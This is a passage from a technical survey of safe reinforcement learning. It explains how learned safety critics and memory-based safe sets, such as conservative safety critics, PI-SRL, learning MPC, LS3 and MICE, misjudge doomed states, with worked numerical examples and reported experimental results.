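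The average cost can hide very bad episodes. If 18 of 20 test episodes have zero cost and the other two have a cost of 90 each, the average is 9, and the policy passes under a limit of 10. Ma and colleagues observed something similar on a task in which a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles. One standard method took dangerous actions in 9.8% of steps on average, just within the 10% limit, but exceeded the limit in 47 of 100 test episodes. Their own method, which applies the limit to each state, averaged 6.1% and exceeded the limit in 8 episodes, but it earned less reward, 7.5 against 11.0.

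Keswani and colleagues state that the benchmark measures average episode cost, not the safety of individual states. Their method passed on all 26 tasks in their main comparison, and its average cost rounded to zero on 10 of them. On one car task, the normalised cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 across three training runs. Since costs cannot be negative, a spread that large means at least one of the three runs exceeded the limit.

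Some methods also rescale the costs in the training records. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a policy that takes the remaining cost budget as an input. They discard trajectories that exceed the limit, then raise the cost labels of the rest so that each trajectory appears to start with the full budget. With a limit of 10, a trajectory that cost 3 has 7 added to the label at every step. The policy can then learn from all trajectories within the limit, and it met the benchmark's limit on 35 of 38 tasks. But a state after which no further cost occurred is now labelled 7 in this trajectory and 1 in a trajectory that cost 9. The label is the limit minus the cost already incurred, so a safety critic trained on these labels would learn how much of the budget was left, not how dangerous the state is.

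## Why learned estimates call doomed states safe

Discounting can cause even a perfectly trained critic to classify a doomed state as safe. Learning from data adds other false-safe errors, which raising the discount factor does not remove. These errors have several causes, and a correction for one may not fix the others.

### Choosing the lowest score picks out errors

A critic for the largest safe set scores a state by its least dangerous action. If the scores contain random errors, the lowest score usually belongs to an action whose danger the network has underestimated. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true failure probability of 0.2, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score is right on average, but the expected lowest score is about 0.05. With a safety threshold of 0.1, the critic would classify the state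 as safe 82% of the time. A critic that estimates safety margins overestimates safety in the same way when it takes the maximum over actions.

The low score then becomes the training target for the actions that lead to this state. If the state before it also has ten equivalent actions and the network adds fresh errors, the expected lowest score there is −0.11, which is impossible for a probability. Much smaller errors also add up. A car sliding on ice towards a wall 20 steps away, with brakes that do nothing, has a correct score of 0.818 at γ = 0.99. With ten brake settings and errors of 0.03 at each step, the estimate falls to about 0.02. In a real network, similar actions tend to have similar errors, which makes the bias smaller.

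Critics that never take an explicit minimum have the same problem, because a policy trained to lower the critic's score will find the actions whose cost it underestimates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang et al., 2024) tested a version of soft actor-critic with an adjustable cost penalty, comparing the critic's predictions with the average cost over 100 episodes under the current policy. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy violated its limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) found the same underestimation in CPO and another penalty method, and corrected it with a memory of unsafe states. Wu and colleagues point out that a cost critic has to be accurate in absolute terms because the agent compares its estimate with a fixed limit, whereas a reward critic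 can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly.

One correction is a pessimistic target: train two critics and use the higher score. For the state above, in which every action has a true value of 0.2, this changes how often a threshold of 0.1 wrongly passes it:

| Actions compared | One critic | Higher of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 23% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 92% |

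The second critic helps a lot with ten actions but little with a hundred. It also leads to more safe states being rejected. Suppose a state at the edge of the safe set has only one safe action, with a true score of 0, and all other actions score far above the threshold. One critic rejects this state 16% of the time, and using the higher of two critics' scores raises that to 29%.

Wu and colleagues use a larger *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. They score each action by the ensemble's mean plus $k$ times its standard deviation. With $k = 2$, a harmless action with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores about 0.2 and fails a threshold of 0.1. To recover some of these rejected actions, they add a term that steadies the policy near a good solution. The agent then collects more data there, the networks' estimates vary less,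 and the estimated boundary moves outwards.

### Failures become rare in the data

As an agent improves, its critic has fewer failures to learn from. Suppose the agent stores its last 100,000 transitions, in episodes of about 500 steps. If one episode in five ends in failure, the stored data includes about 40 failures. If only one in a hundred does, it includes about two, and a training batch of 256 transitions contains one of them roughly once in 200 updates. With failures sampled so rarely, updates for other states can gradually lower the high scores of states near failure.

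Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe the resulting cycle, in which the agent learns to avoid a failure, forgets about it and fails again. They observed this in a toy problem with one state variable and in the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. A large penalty for failing doesn't help once the failed episodes have left the store. Storing everything doesn't solve the problem either, because failures still become a vanishing share of the data. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that after an agent had mastered the video game Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3.

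Lipton and colleagues keep the last $k$ states before each failure in a separate store. They train a "fear model" to predict failure within $k$ steps, drawing half of each batch from this store and half from a store of safe states. The agent subtracts the predicted danger from its reward value. The method did not seem to help when $k$ was too small, because the model then flagged only states where failure was already inevitable.

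Balanced batches also inflate the scores. If danger states make up 1% of experience, a state with a true 1% chance of being a danger state scores 0.5 under balanced training. A threshold of 0.1 then rejects every state whose true chance exceeds about 0.11%. The agent can correct the scores if it knows the original proportions. The labels are also too broad, since a safe state counts as dangerous if the agent happened to drive badly from there.

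### States and actions outside the data

A critic's training data covers only the states someone has visited and the actions they tried there, and anywhere else its score is an extrapolation. In the extreme case, the data contains no failures, so every target for a failure critic is 0 and a network that outputs 0 everywhere fits perfectly. Records of careful drivers contain no failures because the drivers were never 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s. Testing the critic on held-out records from the same drivers would not reveal the problem.

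An agent that can still act will discover some of these errors by entering states wrongly estimated to be safe. *C-MCTS* (2023) deliberately collects such failures in a simulator, gathering the unsafe trajectories that result when the critic underestimates danger and retraining the critic on them. This does not correct overestimates of danger, because the agent avoids those states.

Doing this learning beforehand reduces later failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tested a safety critic for an agent driving around a simulated map. With a pretrained critic, the agent had almost no violations. When it learned the critic as it went, it still had 87% and 83% fewer violations than two baselines, but it had to commit some violations to learn from.

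An agent that learns from a fixed set of records cannot test its estimates by acting. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) addresses this by adding a multiple of an ensemble's spread to its mean, and acknowledges that this narrows the set of policies that count as safe. The spread is useful only where the networks in the ensemble disagree. If they all learned from records without failures, they may all predict 0, even for doomed states.

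### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, take a different approach and build the pessimism into the training loss. The agent needs only a failure flag. Let $D$ be the stored transitions, π the current policy and $y$ the usual training target. The critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

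The last term is standard and pulls the score towards the target. The added term raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the data. The method adapts conservative Q-learning, which uses the added term with the opposite sign to keep reward estimates low.

If the network could fit every action separately, setting the derivative to zero would give

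$$Q(s,a) = y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where β is the share of the stored actions in state $s$ that were $a$. Take α = 0.5, the paper's setting. An action that the policy chooses 20% of the time but that makes up 10% of the data gains 0.5. The extra danger disappears as the data catches up with the policy.

This raises the policy's average danger score but can lower the scores of individual actions. An action that makes up 20% of the data but that the policy now chooses only 1% of the time loses 0.475, so a true score of 0.5 becomes about 0.03. The error does little harm to a policy that rarely takes the action, but it matters more when estimating the largest safe set, because one action with a low score is enough to make a state count as safe.

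The critic also filters actions. The agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest score, even if none is below the threshold. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the permitted failure probability χ and the failure rate in the previous round of training, which is at most 0.0003 with χ = 0.03 and γ = 0.99. In a deterministic system, an action that is certain to lead to failure scores below that only if the failure is more than 800 steps away, so the hidden time limit is longer than the 500-step episodes. But a network is rarely accurate to 0.0003, and choosing the lowest of 100 scores favours actions whose scores are too low, so the added term has to make up for these errors too.

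The main theorem bounds the failure probability of the policy after each update. With high probability, it is at most

$$\chi+\zeta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-\Delta\right).$$

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much the policy's actions add to the danger. The parameter δ limits how far one update may move the policy in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected danger that the new policy's actions cause in any state. The bound stays below χ if α is large enough for Δ to outweigh the two error terms.

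Nobody can compute $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so the paper uses its worst case, 2. With the experiments' settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the condition then requires Δ to exceed 28. The paper caps scores at 1, so no critic can overestimate by that much. The theorem shows that pessimism and small policy changes both reduce risk, but it does not guarantee the safety of the agents in the experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

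They tested the conservative critic in five simulated environments. A point and a car had to avoid traps in a maze, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and within a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The baselines included CPO, a safety critic built from 20 networks, and an algorithm with no safety constraint, which was also tested with a penalty of 10 for failing. The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. CPO and the 20-network critic also approached zero failures, but later.

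Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite often during the first 500 or so episodes, before the critic became accurate. Adding 1,000 state-action records labelled safe or unsafe reduced failures further in the car task. Three values of α, from 0.05 to 5, gave nearly the same performance. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn, however, that too much overestimation would leave no action below the threshold and halt the agent, so they stop searching after 100 samples.

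These experiments counted failures, not misclassified states. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) later compared critics trained on the same data, using two small control problems with known safe sets. Fisac's discounted margin update was more accurate than the conservative critic and the SQRL critic, and needed fewer samples. It had an advantage, however, because it received the distance to failure at every step, while the other two methods are designed for a failure flag. The comparison therefore supports using a margin where one is available, but is weaker evidence about which critic is best without one.

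### The critic describes an older policy

A critic's estimate can also be out of date, correct for an earlier policy but not for the current one. Suppose a car's policy brakes fully at 50 m from a wall. Starting 60 m away at 20 m/s, the car stops with 10 m to spare, so the correct score for that state is 0. Training for speed then teaches the policy to wait until 35 m, and the car crashes from the same state. Most of the stored transitions still come from the earlier policy, so the critic keeps scoring the state near 0 until it learns that braking late leads to a crash. A sign of this error is that failures rise after a policy update while the predicted risk stays the same.

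Smaller policy updates help the critic keep up with the policy but slow learning. Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic mainly on recent episodes, which keeps it current but leaves it with fewer examples of failure.

A third option is to make the critic independent of the task policy. *FAITH* (2026) trains a separate backup policy to choose low-danger actions and uses that policy's action in the critic's target. The task policy learns from reward alone, while a learned filter corrects its actions. The racing method of Chen and colleagues separates the task and backup policies in a similar way. The state at 60 m now correctly counts as safe however late the task policy would brake, but only because the backup can take over in time. If the backup is poorly trained, the estimate excludes states that a better backup could keep safe. *FAITH* describes its result as a practical estimate, not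 a formal certificate, because of approximation errors and discounting.

### When the state leaves out what matters

All of these corrections assume that the agent observes everything that affects safety. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 5 m/s² when cold but only 2.5 m/s² when hot, and the agent cannot measure their temperature. At 60 m and 20 m/s, the car is safe with cold brakes, but with hot ones it is doomed and crashes after 40 steps. If the brakes are hot on 10% of visits, the best possible score at γ = 0.99 is the average, 0.067. With a threshold of 0.1, the state always counts as safe, even when the car is doomed. More data of the same kind will not change this. A threshold below 0.067 would reject the state on every visit, including the 90% when the car could stop.

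The remedy is to give the critic some history, such as how much the car has braked recently. A safety constraint is *non-Markovian* if the current state and action don't determine whether the agent has violated it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) learns such constraints from trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. It uses a recurrent network, which processes a trajectory step by step and updates a vector $h_t$ that summarises the past. At each step, the network outputs a probability that the behaviour is safe. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so a single very low value makes the product low. The policy and a separate safety critic both receive $h_t$ along with the current state.

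In Low and Kumar's experiments, some simulated robots had to keep their average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. Other agents could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 trajectories from an agent trained without constraints and labeled them with a script. The network classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly.

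The method reached its target of 90% safe trajectories in the main tasks. Over 1,000 steps, that target requires the safety probability to average about 0.9999 per step, because the per-step probabilities multiply. A version whose policy and critic did not receive $h_t$ did worse on three of the main tasks but reasonably well on most of the others, perhaps because the current state often reveals something about the past. The training data came from an agent that was free to violate the constraint, which would rarely be acceptable on a physical robot.

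In a follow-up, *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) score each step by dividing the probability that the trajectory is safe so far by the same probability one step earlier. If the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.49, the step scores 0.5. They assume that the probability never rises, because later actions cannot undo a violation. The labels record violations that have already happened, so the low score may come well after the decision that made the violation unavoidable. A critic is still needed to predict future violations. Low and Kumar again require 90% of trajectories to be safe, noting that requiring 100% would make the policy highly conservative.

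*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a short window of recent observations to predict whether each action will soon cause a violation. But a history helps only if it contains the relevant information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found that policies can become unsafe when an agent's compressed representation of the world omits a feature the constraint depends on.

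### When episodes end at failure

Simulators often end an episode when the agent fails. This biases methods that learn from the states an agent goes on to reach, as *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows for contrastive reinforcement learning. It does not bias a failure critic that assigns the value 1 to the failed state.

That method trains an agent to reach goals without a reward. Its critic learns to recognise which states tend to follow a given state and action. For each example, the algorithm picks a state from $h$ steps later, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$. If the episode ended in failure after $L$ more valid states, the later ones do not exist, and the algorithm rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Before rescaling they add up to

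$$Z = 1-\gamma^{L},$$

which Li and colleagues call the *survival mass*. With γ = 0.99, $Z$ is 0.18 if the agent fails after 20 valid states and 0.99 if it lasts for 500. Rescaling therefore multiplies the short trajectory by 5.5 and the long one by almost nothing. An action that reaches the goal and then causes a crash can look as good as one that reaches it and stays there.

Safe-CRL makes two corrections. It multiplies each example's training loss by $Z$, so that short trajectories are not overweighted. It also trains a small network to predict the average $Z$ for each state and action, and adds the logarithm of this prediction to the score that the policy maximises. In effect, this network is a discounted failure critic with the scale reversed, because one minus its prediction estimates the average of $\gamma^L$. It therefore has the same hidden time horizon.

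Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the uncorrected method on 12 simulated navigation and walking tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Safe-CRL survived longer and spent more time at the goal in all 12. The table gives average steps at the goal, average steps before failure or the time limit, and the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at least once:

| Task | Steps at goal, before → after | Steps survived | Reached the goal |
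|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, open ground | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid, open ground | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid, large course with pits | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

The correction to the policy's score produced most of the gain. In a separate test with smaller networks on the humanoid's open-ground task, the correction alone raised time at the goal from 14 to 289 steps, while reweighting the examples raised it only to 28. However, greater caution also made the robot reach the goal in fewer episodes in five of the 12 tasks.

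Safe-CRL can still make false-safe errors because, when the time limit ends an episode, it assumes that the agent would have survived. A robot that is already falling when the limit is reached at step 1,000 therefore counts as a survivor, and the network learns to overestimate $Z$ for the states that led to the fall.

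## Building the set from remembered trajectories

A critic compresses the agent's experience into network weights, and training can blur or erase rare events. The agent can instead store some of the states it has visited and judge a new state by its distance from them. If it stores states that turned out safe, it can treat similar states as safe and all others as risky. If it stores states that turned out dangerous, it can avoid similar states and treat all others as normal. An unfamiliar state therefore counts as risky under the first method and normal under the second.

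### Known and unknown states

In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) build a memory of safe states with a method called PI-SRL. PI-SRL needs a *baseline policy* that performs the task safely but poorly, such as a hand-written controller. It is strictly model-free, and the agent can estimate risk without having to fail.

The memory holds *cases*, each consisting of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the reward that follows. A state $s$ is *known* if it lies within a distance θ of some stored state $s_i$, and *unknown* otherwise. The risk can only be 0 or 1:

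$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_i \lVert s - s_i\rVert < \theta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The estimated safe set is therefore a collection of overlapping balls of radius θ, one around each stored state.

In the first stage, the agent starts with an empty memory and copies the baseline. Whenever the agent is in an unknown state, the baseline chooses the action, and the agent stores the state and action as a new case. In a known state, the agent repeats the action of the nearest case. After 25 to 50 episodes in three of the test tasks, the agent could choose nearly all its actions from memory.

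Consulting the baseline in unknown states is important. For a simulated helicopter, García and Fernández also tried only recording the baseline for 100 episodes. This produced 600,000 cases, but a policy that copied the nearest one kept crashing. They attribute the crashes to the nearest case's action always differing slightly from the baseline's, which carries the helicopter away from the recorded states. In PI-SRL, the baseline takes over when this happens and adds a case, so the memory comes to cover the states that the agent's errors lead to. A memory limited to 49,735 cases was then enough to hover without crashing.

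In the second stage, the agent explores by adding random noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action in known states. If it reaches an unknown state, the baseline acts until the agent is back in a known one. After an episode whose total reward is within 5% of the best so far, the agent adds to its memory the unknown states it visited. It also replaces a stored action if the noisy version led to a better outcome than expected. When the memory is full, the agent deletes the cases it has used least.

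García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states under the baseline. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 m per step of 0.1 s, so θ would be about 2 m. Suppose the car once braked fully 40 m from the wall and stopped just in time. The state 38.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s then counts as known because it is within θ of the stored state, although a car there can no longer stop. A ball around a stored state on the boundary always reaches past the boundary, and a larger θ makes this false-safe error worse.

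The reward rule can also add states to the memory from which failure is unavoidable. In the pole-balancing task, a full episode lasts 10,000 steps and the baseline earns a reward of about 0.93 per step. If the best episode so far earned reward at that rate, an episode that does the same until the pole falls after 9,600 steps still comes within 5% of the best total. The published update rule checks only the total reward, so the agent would then store the states just before the fall as known.

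### How PI-SRL performed

García and Fernández tested the method on four simulated tasks: parking a car (three state variables), balancing a pole on a cart (four), hovering a helicopter in wind (twelve), and running a company against five competitors (twelve). In every task, small noise kept the agent safe but barely improved on the baseline, while larger noise improved the policy but caused failures. In the parking task, σ = 0.0009 caused no collisions. With σ = 0.09, the agent earned the most reward but collided in about 79 of 500 trials. Raising σ to 0.9 increased collisions and lowered the reward.

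The helicopter results were better. With moderate noise, the agent did not crash once in 5,000 episodes. With more noise, it crashed occasionally and scored −7.6 × 10⁷. The method that won a 2009 competition on this task had a similar score, −7.1 × 10⁷, but crashed far more often. García and Fernández also ran a version of Geibel and Wysotzki's method starting from the same memory. It needed about 3,000 episodes of crashes to learn the helicopter's risk function, and in the company task it never encountered enough bankruptcies to learn one.

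The known set lost states as well as gaining them. In the parking task, the first memory contained a long route around one side of an obstacle. By trial 200 the agent had found a shorter route around the other side and deleted the old one, so the states on the long route were unknown again, although they had not become dangerous. The memory approximates the safe set of the current policy and its baseline, which can be much smaller than the largest safe set.

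### Past successes as targets for a planner

A memory of safe states can also tell a planner where its plans may end. In *model predictive control*, a controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, takes the first one, and then plans again. A short plan can look harmless and still end in a doomed state. *Learning model predictive control* prevents this by requiring each plan to end in a state from an earlier successful run. Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016), in *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control*, call these states the *sampled safe set*:

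$$\mathcal{SS}^j = \bigcup_{i \in M^j}\ \bigcup_{t \ge 0} \{x_t^i\},$$

where $x_t^i$ is the state at time $t$ of lap $i$, and $M^j$ lists the successful laps up to lap $j$.

Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s and plans one second ahead. Coasting would bring it to 40 m at 20 m/s. If an earlier run passed through that state and then stopped in time, the planner may use this plan, because the car could repeat the rest of that run. Once the car is at 40 m, another second of coasting would bring it to 20 m, still at 20 m/s. No successful run contains that state, so the planner has to brake. Stopping takes four seconds, but a one-second plan is long enough because the stored run supplies the rest.

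In a deterministic system, the sampled set is control invariant. Each stored state comes with an action that led to the next one, and Rosolia and colleagues assume that the car can stay on the road after the finish line. If the model is exact, the method guarantees that the car keeps satisfying its constraints from lap to lap and that its lap time never increases.

A racing car has no exact model, because the grip of its tyres changes with speed and road surface. Rosolia and colleagues estimate the dynamics from recorded data near the current state, so the guarantees no longer strictly hold. They found that searching thousands of separate points could be too slow for real-time control, so they fit smooth curves to the two most recent laps and let a plan end at any weighted average of the two. This works on an open road, but if one lap had passed an obstacle on the left and the other on the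 right, their average could hit it. They tested the controller on a single corner in a detailed vehicle simulator. It started from a slow first run and improved with each repetition until it settled on a steady trajectory.

*ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to nonlinear systems with random disturbances. Its exact safe set contains every state that the policy could reach under any disturbance within known limits, together with a goal region where the system can stay. With this set, the controller never violates its constraints, and its expected cost does not rise from one iteration to the next.

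Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a version that approximates the set from five runs per iteration. It counts a state as safe if it lies within a distance α of a stored state, the same rule PI-SRL uses. They acknowledge that the sampled set, although more accurate with more runs, is not control invariant, so the guarantee does not apply to the version they tested.

Their main addition is a way to enlarge the set on purpose. The controller starts from a stored state, leaves the set in a chosen direction, and must be back inside after a fixed number of steps. If all five attempts succeed, the next iteration can start from a state near the end of one of these excursions. In a navigation task, the demonstrations started 25 units from the goal, and 16 iterations moved the starting point out to 70 units without a constraint violation. In another task, a controller without demonstrations learned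 to swing a pendulum upright in 18 iterations.

### Learning the set from images

Comparing a state with every stored one takes longer as the memory grows, and distances between raw images are a poor measure of how similar the states are. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna et al., 2021) replaces the comparison with a neural network. The method first compresses each camera image to 32 numbers, then trains a classifier to separate states on trajectories that reached the goal from all other states. A state counts as safe if the classifier gives it a high enough score.

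Labelling whole trajectories in this way is unfair to states early in a failed run. A robot may be in a perfectly good position and then make one bad move. Wilcox and colleagues correct for this with a recursive training target:

$$f(s_t) \leftarrow \max\big\{\, \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal S}(s_t),\ \gamma_{\mathcal S}\, f(s_{t+1}) \,\big\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal S}$ is 1 if the state lies on a successful trajectory and 0 otherwise. The rule is sound in a deterministic system, because if an action leads from a non-failure state to a safe one, the first state is safe too. With $\gamma_{\mathcal S} = 0.9$, states one, two and three steps before a state that scores 1 get targets of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. A threshold of 0.8 therefore extends the set by two steps beyond the successful trajectories.

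The planner imagines several steps ahead with a learned dynamics model, and the plan has to end in the safe set. A second classifier rejects plans that pass through constraint violations. Wilcox and colleagues tested the method in simulation on steering a point around an obstacle, reaching with a two-joint arm, and pushing three blocks without knocking them off a table. The table shows the share of training episodes that succeeded and the share that violated a constraint:

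| Task | With the safe set | Without the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% succeeded, 0.5% violated | 81.8%, 1.9% |
| Reaching | 87.0%, 10.2% | 73.6%, 24.7% |
| Pushing | 64.8%, 10.7% | 36.6%, 12.2% |

The set clearly helped the robot complete its tasks. It also reduced violations in the first two, but the difference in the pushing task was within the margin of error. A model-free algorithm that started from demonstrations violated constraints in 3.3% of pushing episodes but succeeded in only 42.5%. Wilcox and colleagues attribute its low violation rate to spending less time near the edge of the table. The recursive target made little difference in navigation, sped up learning in the reaching task, and mattered most in pushing. On a real surgical robot guiding a cable around an obstacle, LS3 improved on its demonstrations and violated constraints less often than two model-free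 methods, which failed to learn the task.

The algorithm weakens the set as a safety constraint by lowering the threshold when the robot is furthest from states known to be safe. If no plan ends in the set, the algorithm multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and searches again. After three reductions, a threshold of 0.8 has fallen to 0.41. If half of the runs through some state succeed and the other half crash at the next step, the classifier learns a score of about 0.5 for that state, so it now counts as safe.

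All of these planners use a dynamics model. Thananjeyan and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known, Rosolia and colleagues estimate part of them, and Wilcox and colleagues learn them from data. The set comes from experience, so a model-free agent could build it too. But the agent could not use it in the same way, because it cannot predict whether a sequence of actions will end inside the set.

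### Remembering danger

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores recent unsafe states rather than safe ones. It adds an artificial cost to states that resemble them, to counter the critic's underestimation of cost.

The memory stores every state in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. To speed up the search, the method multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix, which shortens the list of numbers while roughly preserving distances. It then finds the ten stored states nearest to the current state and computes the *intrinsic cost*

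$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}\,, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th of them. Each term is 1 for an identical state, 0.09 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.001 at a distance of 1. The sum works as a soft count of how often the agent has had trouble here. Ten identical states give an intrinsic cost of 3.16, ten at a distance of 0.1 give 0.95, and ten at a distance of 1 give only 0.10.

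The critic then trains on $c + \beta c^I$, where $c$ is the real cost. Gao and colleagues first normalise the intrinsic cost $c^I$ but give no formula, even though its scale affects how strongly the memory counts against the cost limit. The weight β partly compensates for the scale, because the algorithm raises β when the critic's predictions are lower than the costs on sampled trajectories and lowers β when they are higher.

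With this rule the memory contains failures but not the doomed states that lead to them. For the car it would contain the moment of impact, at 0 m and 10 m/s. The state at 30 m and 20 m/s is almost 32 units away from that, so its own intrinsic cost is practically zero. The critic still has to carry the added cost back over 20 steps, as it does with the real cost. Lipton and colleagues' fear model also stores the last states before each failure. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar change for tasks with noisy costs, where the memory would store states whose expected future cost is high.

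### What the MICE guarantees cover

Gao and colleagues prove a limit on the expected cost of the policy after each update:

$$J_C \le d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, φ restricts how far one update can move the policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's actions produce in any state. $I$ is the discounted total of the added cost $\beta c^I$ under the new policy. CPO has the same bound without $I$, so the memory tightens the bound. The bound is still very loose. With the experiments' settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400ε, so even an ε of 0.1 allows the cost to exceed $d - I$ by 140.

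Under a second theorem, the critic converges to the correct cost if there are finitely many states, the critic is a table instead of a network, and every state-action pair is visited infinitely often. The theorem also depends on a factor of $\gamma^n$ in the rule for β, where $n$ is the number of updates. This factor shrinks the added cost to zero. As it does, $I$ also goes to zero and the first bound becomes the same as CPO's. The factor also weakens later corrections. At γ = 0.99 it is below 0.007 by update 500, so an agent that discovers a new danger late in training gets little help from its memory.

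The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots had to run under a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE exceeded the cost limit less than the other methods and earned similar or higher reward in most tasks. In the running tasks, Gao and colleagues report no constraint violations during training. However, the cost limit applies to total cost, so an agent can stay within it and still enter some dangerous states.

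Two comparisons suggest that the memory is responsible for the improvement. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so adding cost in the right places is what helped. Taking the higher of two critics' estimates reduced the underestimation, but MICE brought the error closer to zero and violated the limit less. Using more neighbours made the policy safer but slowed training.

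### What a stored run proves

If a run in a deterministic system ends somewhere the agent can stay, all the states in that run belong to the largest safe set, but a different policy may still fail from them. For this reason, PI-SRL stores the action along with the state, and learning model predictive control relies on being able to repeat the rest of the run.

When outcomes are random, one successful run doesn't mean the same actions will succeed again. García and Fernández demonstrated this with the parking task, building a memory while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbed the steering. When the car followed this memory with little exploration, it never collided. When they raised the noise to 0.3, it collided repeatedly even with exploration switched off, and at still higher noise it collided in every episode. The memory started with the same cases and known states, but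 these were now a poor guide to safety.

Repeating a run is a slow way to establish that it is safe. An excursion that fails 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, an agent would need 299 attempts without a failure. Continuous states make this harder because two runs rarely pass through the same state, so the agent has to pool runs through neighbouring states and assume that those states are equally dangerous.

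### When distance misleads

That assumption is often wrong. For the car, an extra 1 m/s lengthens the braking distance by 4.1 m at 20 m/s but by only 1.1 m at 5 m/s. Ordinary Euclidean distance treats a difference of 1 m/s like a difference of 1 m at every speed, and no fixed rescaling of the two variables is right everywhere. Someone who knows how cars work could use a better rule, which the data alone do not supply: any state both further from the wall and slower than a stored success is also safe.

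A single image also doesn't show speed. A picture taken 30 m from the wall looks the same at 5 m/s, which is safe, as at 20 m/s, which is not. Wilcox and colleagues gave their reaching robot several successive images for this reason. Even then, a network that learns to compress images keeps what helps to reproduce them, so it may lose a difference of a few pixels that decides whether the robot can stop.

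*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) measures closeness to danger by the share of actions that are still safe. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and can brake at any rate from 0 to 5 m/s² for the next step. At 42 m from the wall, all of these choices leave it able to stop. At 41 m it has to brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more, so half of the range is safe. At 40 m only full braking works, and any closer nothing does. The measure falls from 100% to 0 over the last 2 m in which the car can still stop.

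An agent can estimate this quantity without a model of the dynamics. After taking an action, it scores that state-action pair by the share of actions in the next state that it currently estimates to be safe, or 0 if the action led to failure. It has tried only a few of those next actions, so a statistical model estimates the safety of the rest from similar cases. If the agent starts by treating every action as unsafe, it stays in the all-unsafe solution that Castellano and colleagues avoid with their known-safe pairs.

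The number of variables limits every method that relies on nearby examples. If each variable's range is divided into ten parts, two variables give 100 cells and ten variables give 10 billion. With ten variables, a memory of a million states could cover at most 0.01% of the cells. PI-SRL handled twelve variables with fewer than 50,000 cases because a hovering helicopter stays close to one position and speed. This kind of memory covers states near behaviour the agent has already practised, and the method treats nearly all other states as unknown.

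### When to drop a memory

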